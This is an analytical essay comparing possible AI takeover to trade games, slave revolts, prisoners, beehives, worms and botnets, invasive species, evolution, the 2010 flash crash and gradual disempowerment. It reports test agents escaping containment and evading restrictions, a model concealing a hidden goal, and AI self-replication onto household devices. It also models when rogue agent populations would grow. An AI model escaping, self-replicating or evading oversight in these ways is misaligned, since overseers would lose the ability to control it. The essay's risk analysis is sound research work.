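If each side expects the other to trade, both do better by trading. Salib and Goldstein support this with evidence from human conflicts. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today.

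Mutual attack is still stable in this game, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The more each side expects to gain from trade, the less it needs to trust the other. If the total is 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. If the total is 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to trade.

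#### Weak points in the model

Salib and Goldstein treat a trade in the distant future as worth the same as one today. They say that without this assumption, the trading partners would generally just need more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total can't exceed 3,000, however many trades they make. The total can pass 5,000 only if the loss is below 0.06 per cent per trade. Millions of quick trades a year could easily meet that condition, while a few large contracts might not.

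The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, however rich both sides become. In reality, a richer victim would be worth more to rob, so the temptation to seize everything might grow with the wealth that trade creates, even though a court protects small bargains.

Another difficulty is that the model treats all AI systems as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be accurate if the first human-level system exists as millions of copies with the same goals. But then the copies would in effect be one enormous property owner instead of many small ones. Salib and Goldstein therefore would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely. The systems could quickly outnumber humans, and the copies might coordinate so well that they no longer had a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein also oppose rights to privacy and self-improvement, which would make it harder for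 people to know how strong the systems were.

Property also matters only to a system that has a use for it. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and most of them stopped running within days, so the right to a bank account would probably not have kept them away from Hugging Face.

#### When AI systems no longer need to trade

The most serious objection is that capable AI systems may have nothing to gain from human labour. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant despite being faster herself. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers and save its own computing power for more valuable work.

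Whether trade protects people depends on what the AI systems are short of. They can copy themselves, so they will not run short of time, but they may run short of chips or energy. A system short of chips could gain by hiring people, who do not need advanced chips to live. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of it would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a very capable system might solve its energy problem, for instance with nuclear fusion, and then have a reason to trade again.

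The date when human labour becomes worthless matters even before it arrives, because cooperation in the model requires that trade have no known end. If AI systems could foresee a date after which people would be of no use, they would have no reason to keep the peace on the last day of trade. People would expect this and attack the day before, the systems would anticipate that and attack even earlier, and so on back to the present.

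Rights could also make a later war worse, because AI systems might use the delay and the money to become too strong to resist. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems would be barred from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and they would have to report how they use their computing power. A system that broke these rules could lose its money or its right to trade. They would also have people keep some means of hurting an attacker, such as a way to cripple production of advanced chips if AI systems took over.

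Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights is more likely to help than harm, because conflict is "practically assured" without them. That follows from the game they chose to model the conflict. If conflict is unlikely even without rights, giving AI systems property adds a new risk while doing little to reduce the risk of conflict.

### What slave revolts show

Enslaved people rarely won freedom through numbers alone. In Jamaica in 1831, they outnumbered white people by roughly ten to one. As many as 60,000 joined a revolt that began at Christmas, but soldiers and militia crushed it within weeks. The brutality of the response did help persuade the British Parliament to abolish slavery two years later.

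The main exception was Saint-Domingue, a French colony where nearly 500,000 enslaved people lived alongside about 30,000 white people. The enslaved people revolted in 1791, after the French Revolution had divided the colony's rulers. Spain, an enemy of France, armed some of the rebels, and leaders such as Toussaint Louverture built a disciplined army. Yellow fever later killed much of the force that Napoleon sent to retake the colony, and the British navy cut off the survivors. The colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. The rebels' numbers helped them win, as did their organisation, foreign support, disease and divisions among their enemies.

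The historian Eugene Genovese, in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), identified conditions that made slave revolts in the Americas more likely, including a large majority of enslaved people, divisions among the rulers, room for the enslaved to develop their own leaders, and wild country where rebels could settle. AI copies are already numerous enough to meet the first condition. A rival company or government could provide outside help, and hidden computers could serve as a refuge, though they would need a supply of electricity.

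Rebels often struggled to keep their plans secret. In Virginia in 1800 and South Carolina in 1822, enslaved people told white owners about planned revolts, and the authorities seized the leaders before they could act. None of OpenAI's agents alerted a human in July, but nobody had offered them a reward for doing so. AI agents can also exchange messages in seconds, whereas slaveholders restricted enslaved people's travel and meetings and often made it illegal to teach them to read.

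Slaveholders also made bargains with some rebels. In 1739 Britain recognised the freedom and land of the Maroons, communities in Jamaica founded largely by people who had escaped slavery. In return the Maroons agreed to hand over future runaways, and in 1760 they helped put down another major revolt. This supports Salib and Goldstein's view that AI systems with something to lose might side with people. But Britain offered the treaty only after years of failing to defeat the Maroons, much later than Salib and Goldstein recommend.

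Enslaved people wanted freedom because they were human beings whom others bought, beat and separated from their families. Anyone who uses slave revolts to predict whether AI systems would revolt has to show separately that the systems have some comparable motive.

### Prisoners

David Krueger, the AI safety researcher who compares agents to bees, also compares OpenAI's test agents to prison inmates. He asked CBS News to imagine removing the handcuffs from a group of prisoners to see how they behave. The prisoners would find it easier to cooperate and to contact allies outside, as OpenAI's agents did when they got onto the internet. Krueger leads an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development.

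The comparison to prisoners captures a real mistake in the July test. Some of the agents' safeguards were switched off, so the test needed stronger containment than usual, but the containment failed. A prison would similarly need to check that its doors were locked before removing prisoners' handcuffs.

The July evidence suggests that, for OpenAI's agents, escape was a way to pass the test. This is much weaker evidence of a desire for freedom than escape for its own sake would be. Comparing AI agents to prisoners makes it easy to assume that the agents have this desire anyway, because most prisoners want to leave even while handcuffed.

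Laboratory evidence for such a desire is also limited. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which a version of Claude planned to hide its true goal until it had passed every evaluation. Anthropic had deliberately made that version misaligned to test whether it would hide its misalignment. The experiment is evidence that a model can conceal a bad goal, but not that models normally acquire one.

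Handcuffs restrain prisoners without changing what they want, whereas some AI safeguards are part of a model's training or instructions and affect what it tries to do. Removing those safeguards could cause bad behaviour as well as permit it.

An experimenter could test whether agents generally want to escape by giving them solvable tasks and an easy way out of the test environment. If agents left only when their tasks were impossible, developers could prevent many escapes by removing such tasks or letting agents report that they were stuck. If agents with solvable tasks also left, Krueger's comparison would be much more accurate. Strong isolation is necessary either way, because an agent that breaks out to improve its score can do as much damage as one that wants to be free.

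## AI systems compared to swarms, botnets and invasive species

Bees, computer worms and invasive species can overwhelm a stronger opponent through their numbers, without wanting to rule it or escape from it. Comparing AI systems to them therefore relies less on motives than comparing AI systems to slaves or prisoners, which assumes that the systems want something, such as freedom. Comparisons with swarms, worms and invasive species raise the question of whether a population of agents could organise itself and keep growing.

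### Beehives

David Krueger told CBS News that a bee colony is a useful analogy for an AI swarm. Bees gather food, fight off predators and reproduce, all of which helps the hive survive. They divide up the work without orders from the queen.

A forager that returns with nectar has to find a younger bee to take it from her. If she finds one quickly, she is likely to perform a waggle dance, which sends more bees to the same flowers. If she has to wait, she performs a different dance, which brings more bees to receive nectar. No bee knows how much nectar the colony is collecting, but collecting and receiving stay roughly in balance.

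OpenAI's agents also divided work through local signals, such as requests, notes and shared files. A group that works this way has no commander to remove, so its opponents have to disrupt the signals. Beekeepers do this with smoke, which masks the scent that guard bees use to raise the alarm. In early July, a repair at OpenAI similarly disrupted the agents' signals by erasing their messages, but the agents soon started a new message board.

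Bees cooperate largely because they are relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share the gene by descent. A worker bee has few offspring to lose. By dying in defence of the hive, she can help her mother produce thousands of sisters and so pass on more of her genes than by saving herself.

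A hive depends on policing as well as kinship, because relatedness does not remove every conflict. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A queen usually mates with ten or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. If the workers in a colony have ten fathers between them, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her relatedness to another worker's sons averages only 0.15. More of her genes are therefore passed on if the colony raises the queen's sons. Workers police each other by eating most of the eggs that other workers lay.

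Relatedness matters among bees because the relatives they help pass on the gene for helping. Copies of an AI model have identical weights, which looks like a relatedness of 1, but helping another copy does not produce offspring with the same weights, because the developer decides which model to train and run next.

For copies of a model, the closest equivalent to relatedness in bees is the reward used in training. If a developer rewards agents for the group's result, training strengthens their tendency to help one another. If each agent is rewarded only for beating the others, training can make identical copies compete. Developers can change this reward, which gives them a control over cooperation that beekeepers lack. In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the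 agents in the July attack communicated because "they were rewarded for communicating with each other", which agrees with OpenAI's account.

In Krueger's comparison, a swarm also has a purpose that OpenAI's agents lacked. A bee colony lives to produce more bees and colonies, while the agents were trying to pass a test. The agents would be much more like a hive if they could add to their own numbers.

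### When a population of agents would take off

Crawley and Tanaka use ecology to work out when a population of misaligned agents would grow without permission. A population gains a unit (an active system that can help add more) when its members start another agent or recruit one already running. It loses a unit when an agent runs out of computing budget or somebody finds it and shuts it down.

Suppose first that every unit works alone. In each round, meaning the time that one attempt takes, a unit succeeds in adding others with probability *q*. A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units drop out. If there are *N* units, then on average

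change per round = *N* × (κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if *q* is above the break-even point, μ ÷ κ, which is 0.2 when κ is 2 and μ is 0.4. With *q* at 0.1, a population of 1,000 gains 200 and loses 400, and a population of 10,000 gains 2,000 and loses 4,000, so both shrink. Starting with more agents doesn't prevent this, because whether a population grows depends only on how capable each agent is and how good the defences are.

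#### What collaboration changes

Now suppose that all the units work on one joint attempt, and that a success lets each of them add κ units on average. The chance of success, *p*(*N*), depends on the size of the group:

change per round = *N* × (κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

To estimate *p*(*N*), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, only some of which work. Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths to examine, so each level takes much more work than the one before. They assume that each extra level solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. This gives

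*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N* ÷ *N*₀)^(−β)

Here *p*₀ is the measured success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents. The number β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, describes how much extra agents help. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

The critical population size is the size at which the success rate reaches the break-even point, *p*\*:

critical size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀) ÷ (1 − *p*\*)]^(1/β)

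In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the break-even point is 20 per cent and β is 0.035. The fraction in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1 ÷ 0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives 463 agents. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent of its previous value, but almost five doublings lower it from 0.9 to 0.8. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would expect the population to die out, but a group of 500 of the same agents would grow in number on average.

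Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water containing toxic silver survived longer in a group than alone. In a strong Allee effect, a population below the critical size shrinks, for example because animals that are too thinly spread cannot find mates. In a weak Allee effect, a larger population does better than a smaller one, but there is no critical size.

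The critical size is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one number in the example and applies the same formula.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 | 86 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15 per cent of the time | 90 |
| Break-even point of 30 per cent | 21,000 |

The last row is encouraging for defenders. Since the break-even point is μ ÷ κ, shutting down agents one and a half times as fast would make the critical size 45 times as large. But the same sensitivity makes the critical size very hard to estimate reliably. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting software flaws. They got collaboration gains from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example, that range alone would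 put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800 agents.

Collaboration gains may also shrink as groups get larger. As a rough check, treating the test scores for rebuilding the program pandoc in Microsoft's Agensh experiment as success rates gives a gain of about 0.061 between 1 and 128 agents, but 0.043 between 128 and 1,024. If gains do shrink, a threshold calculated from small groups would be too low.

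#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the fraction of agents lost per round stays constant as the population grows. But large groups are easier to notice, as OpenAI's agents were when their traffic crashed a service. If losses rose fast enough with size, the population would stop growing or never take off. The model also assumes agents don't run short of computers or stolen login details. Once they did, each success would add fewer units.

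Another assumption is that a success benefits every member of the group. This is reasonable if the agents discover something they can all use at once. It is less reasonable if they break into a company whose machines have room for only 500 more agents, however large the group is. With μ at 0.4, a population above 1,250 would lose more than 500 agents per round, so it would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

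Crawley and Tanaka calculate what happens if extra agents contribute less than the basic model assumes:

- If useful work grows more slowly than the group, the threshold in their example rises to about 1,714 agents.
- If work levels off because of a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, the threshold is about 550. With a collaboration gain below about 0.026, no population grows.
- If large groups get in their own way so badly that total work falls, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

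The equation also gives only the average outcome, whereas a joint attempt either succeeds or fails. With κ at 2 and μ at 0.4, a population at the critical size of 463 has a 20 per cent chance of growing to about 1,200 in the next round and an 80 per cent chance of shrinking to about 280. Most populations of the critical size would therefore die out, unless each round changed their size only slightly.

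Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and say it does not establish whether present populations are near a threshold. OpenAI has published results on hacking-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, although it ran about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. None of the hacking-related tests asked agents to add members to a population, so the results do not measure what the model describes. The model's most useful result, which holds for a wide range of inputs, is that testing a small group can be misleading.

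### Worms and botnets

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. He apparently did not mean to cause damage. The worm usually checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway. Copies piled up until many machines were too slow to use.

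A friend of Morris sent an anonymous apology with advice on how to stop the worm, but the disruption delayed the message. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm's code and had working fixes within days. The US government then funded a centre to coordinate responses to future incidents. In 1990, a court convicted Morris of computer fraud.

The 1988 worm spread because it copied itself, thousands of machines had the same weaknesses, and it moved faster than people could respond. Malicious AI agents could have all these advantages, and they might also cause harm by accident. The worm worked on only two types of computer, and once programmers understood one copy, they understood them all. It also could not learn, whereas AI agents might find new weaknesses when people repaired the old ones. However, the worm was a small program that added little to the cost of running a computer,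 while a capable AI model needs a great deal of memory and computing power.

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that an operator controls. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes Mirai, a botnet made from everyday devices such as routers and internet-connected cameras. In 2016 its operators aimed it at Sony's PlayStation Network and also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites. The attack on Dyn made Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many users in the United States and Europe, though the operators did not have to hijack those companies' computers.

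#### Amodei's warning

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei described OpenAI's July agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and imagined a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Many security experts thought the claim went too far. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because it is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Misra likewise said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that there is no central switch or single operating system to attack.

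This diversity is a defence, and it helped to limit the Morris worm, but many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. ETV Bharat notes that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software providers. The experts' objections are therefore better reasons to doubt a takeover of the whole internet than to doubt the damage Amodei predicts.

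Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run once they have hijacked their devices, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its owner can monitor them and cut them off. If they use a freely available model, someone has to pay for the hardware. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Neither limit would apply if agents could run on the devices they hijacked.

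#### Evidence on replication

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can copy themselves onto other machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a 2026 study in which versions of Claude Opus broke into a test machine and set up a working copy there more than 80 per cent of the time in some scenarios. Success rates had risen sharply within a year. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result as a worm "with a planner attached".

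On October 12, Anthropic published tests of whether AI could spread through cheap household devices. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests with some security measures removed. Anthropic expects small models to reach this ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

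The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also ran a small Google model across 15 television boxes. Splitting a model between devices answers part of Lee's objection, because hijacked hardware would cost the agents nothing. But counting devices would then overstate the number of agents. By Crawley and Tanaka's rule, 15 boxes running one model together count as at most one unit, so a million hijacked boxes would be at most about 67,000 units.

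Growth on such weak hardware would be slow, because parts of the process could take days. If every unit added one more every five days and defenders removed none, the population would double 20 times in 100 days, growing from one unit to about a million. The Morris worm, by comparison, spread across the country overnight. A slow worm gives defenders time to repair devices if they notice it and the owners cooperate. But many people never update a television box, and Anthropic notes that there would be no central point to switch off.

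Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear. He was less impressed by Anthropic's demonstration, which involved a trivial break-in on a simulated network. The makers of the Mirai botnet also infected many kinds of device, but people had to adapt the software for each new type. AI could do that work, and Bailey thinks this would change "the economics between attackers and defenders" without creating a new kind of attack. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration" in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*.

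Together, the tests make a small self-spreading population plausible, especially if a person starts it deliberately, but they do not show that it would grow against real defences. Showing that would require measuring how many new units each unit adds before its owner or a security company removes it, which is the comparison of κ*q* with μ in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

Fear of AI botnets can also lead people to suspect them where none exist. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration in November 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. Mullin was 98 per cent certain that they were not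 cyberattacks.

### Invasive species

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of technology, compares rogue AI agents to an invasive species. He told CBS News that such a species "can displace what is there natively" and that AI systems could invade cyberspace in a similar way.

People often introduce invasive species on purpose. In 1935 the Australian sugar industry brought about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging its crop. The toads had little effect on the beetles, but they spread across northern Australia and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. Releasing them was a mistake even though they were not hostile. Similarly, a company might release AI agents to do a useful job and find that they spread, use up other people's computing resources and are very hard to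 remove.

Most introductions of this kind fail, however. By ecologists' rule of thumb, about one in ten introduced species establishes itself in the wild, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Some introduced populations die out because too few animals arrived, which is another example of the Allee effect.

American foresters use this effect against the spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip trees of leaves. They find small new colonies and spread an artificial scent that keeps males from finding females. A colony that falls below its critical size tends to disappear by itself, so they don't have to kill every moth. If AI agents depend on collaboration to spread, defenders could likewise stop them by cutting their communications and removing most of them. This would not work against agents that could spread alone, and surviving agents could pass on what the larger group had learned.

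The comparison with invasive species makes an invasion by AI agents seem more permanent than it would have to be. Invasive toads eat insects that nobody controls, while agents need electricity and computers that somebody owns. The owner can wipe a computer and restore it from a clean copy, but nobody can do that with a lake or a forest. The comparison is much more useful for explaining why prevention is cheaper than removal. Countries inspect cargo and quarantine animals at the border, and developers can isolate agents and limit which systems they reach before anything goes wrong.

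### Whether natural selection favours AI

A species that invades new territory may also evolve there. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve under the pressure of competition, and that the winners are likely to be dangerous. Natural selection doesn't require genes or sex. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet them all:

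- Variation: developers build many systems that behave differently.
- Retention: new versions keep many features of earlier ones, because developers reuse weights, data and methods.
- Differences in fitness: some versions spread more than others, because companies and customers choose them.

Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to favour systems that do more work with less supervision. A company whose AI has to wait for human approval will lose business to one whose AI doesn't. Systems that deceive people when it benefits them, gain influence or make themselves hard to replace will also tend to spread. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning only that it helps a system spread at others' expense. He adds that species rarely sacrifice themselves for other species, so people have little reason to expect evolution to make AI kind.

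An objection to comparing AI systems with evolving organisms is that developers choose which systems survive. Wheat has evolved under human control for thousands of years and has become more useful to farmers. OpenAI made such a choice after the July attack, when it shut down its research model and the models derived from it, ending that line of descent.

Hendrycks can reply that competition limits developers' choices about which traits to select. If rivals cut corners on safety, a careful company may have to do the same or lose its customers. Selection can also favour traits that nobody chose, as when OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. But competition can also discourage bad behaviour, since customers dislike agents that delete their files, and a government can make dangerous systems unprofitable by fining the companies that sell them. Hendrycks himself proposes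 changing the pressures by designing better motives for AI systems, limiting what they can do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. His argument gives a good reason to expect pressure towards dangerous traits, but it does not establish that this will outweigh the pressures against them.

The argument would be much stronger for agents that spread without permission, because no developer would be choosing among them. The agents that copied themselves fastest and escaped detection would become more common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Selection requires variation, so exact copies would not evolve, just as the Morris worm never did. But agents can vary in the notes and instructions they pass on, and Anthropic wrote in its October study that a realistic worst case might be a swarm of different models with different ways of spreading.

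Evolution of this kind could still take some time. A variety that leaves 10 per cent more copies per round than the rest would need about 48 rounds to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half. If each round lasts five days, that is about eight months, during which defenders could adapt too. Agents that can rewrite their own instructions would not have to wait for chance variations, so they could change much faster.

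## AI systems compared to markets and bureaucracies

Competition can favour dangerous AI systems even if nobody wants it to, just as markets and bureaucracies can harm people without anyone intending it. A bank run, for example, ruins depositors who were each only trying to protect their savings. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call such dangers from AI systemic. They arise from how AI fits into larger social systems, no single actor intends them, and responsibility is hard to assign. Anyone who takes this view will look at rules and incentives before the goals of any particular AI system.

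### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. The two US agencies that regulate shares and futures reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September:

1. Worries about Greek debt had already lowered prices that day, and many buyers had withdrawn.
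2. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so from 2:41 they began selling, often to one another.
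4. The extra trading made the fund's program sell faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200.
5. By 2:45 pm, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to rise.
6. Meanwhile, many firms' systems had stopped trading ordinary shares because the price movements looked like errors. With few serious offers left, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

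The program was meant to keep its sales in proportion to the market, so each minute it sold 9% of the number of contracts traded in the minute before. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, it would sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to own them. The whole sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which also took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

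Experts still argue over how much of the crash this one sale caused. Navinder Sarao, a British trader who was active that day, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with large orders he planned to cancel. But the programs that spread the crash mostly followed their owners' instructions.

AI agents can get into similar loops because they also react to one another faster than people can follow, and each sees only part of the situation. Their errors may be harder to notice than a crash in prices. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that a supervisor can take their agreement for several successful checks. However, an AI agent can consider whether an instruction still makes sense, which the fund's program could not. This is only a partial safeguard, since OpenAI's agents in July reasoned at length and still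 spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

In the 2010 flash crash, the exchange could stop all trading in E-mini futures at once, and cancelling trades undid some of the damage. Nobody can pause every AI agent that works through email, websites and rented servers, or undo the leak of a password. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, describes a much worse case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In it, two countries each set up a system that detects attacks and retaliates with everything they have, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Having people make the decision does not help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

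Share prices recovered after the 2010 flash crash partly because some investors had their own estimates of what companies were worth and bought when prices fell far below them. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can do sudden damage, but not that the damage would be permanent. A permanent loss of control would require a process that also removed the people who could repair the damage.

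### The production web

Critch's main story is about such a process. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries can agree on terms with one another faster, so they increasingly do business among themselves. Eventually, they need nothing from companies outside the group, which Critch calls a production web.

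Because the web's workers leave with generous severance packages and everyone enjoys cheap goods, it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the web no longer serves them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate quickly enough to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then grow faster, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who takes which step.

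Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and someone who wanders off will rejoin. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

Competition alone does not explain why the companies would stop serving their owners. An automated company loyal to its shareholders could join the web, produce just as efficiently and pay them the profits. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives are opaque and only roughly match what anyone wanted, so the story depends partly on misaligned AI. Even loyal companies can damage things that nobody owns, as when a factory makes money for its shareholders by polluting a river. Governments normally deal with such problems, so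 the outcome depends heavily on whether they would still be able and willing to.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments might not be willing, because they serve people partly out of need. Their argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
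2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces that labour and thought.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
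6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to survive.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not mean that workers were safe.

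People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose they direct 90 per cent of an economy and AI systems direct the other 10 per cent. If the human part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI part by 20 per cent, after 20 years people will have 80 per cent more but direct only 30 per cent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses can outbid people for land and energy, so that people can no longer afford necessities.

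States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them, while one funded by oil can more easily ignore them. Income from AI could have the same effect as oil income. Soldiers and police can also limit a government's power by refusing to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey any order.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote but no longer work. Strong institutions can evidently survive after governments lose some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them, although nobody has tested this in a country where hardly anyone works.

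Culture has depended on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroyed its followers would normally die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild example of an idea spreading through AI systems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and users can now get other companies' models to imitate the character with a few lines of text.

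#### How the three systems affect one another

Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and looser rules or friendlier public opinion then bring them more profit. This cycle can make it harder to use one system to repair another.

Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it protects people from manipulative AI by controlling what AI systems may say, it gains power over what citizens hear.

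The links between the economy, culture and the state could also work in people's favour, since voters who still have influence can regulate companies before they become too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful effects to prevail because all three systems face the same pressure to replace people with AI. Their argument therefore depends on how strong that pressure is, which they do not measure.

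#### Objections and replies

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep their economic power even without wages, because they own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax any surplus. A few people would likely become extremely powerful, which is bad but would not disempower humanity.

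But ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so this reply implies that people would depend more on governments. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats were not ruined, so their history is better evidence of a relative loss of power than of an absolute one.

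According to the same forum post, it is hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were aligned, because truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders, who are few enough to agree on a response. The post's guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

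Defenders of the argument respond that AI systems may be loyal to an institution rather than to the person at its head. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. This example only partly supports their case, because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against one and executed him, and a later king fled the country.

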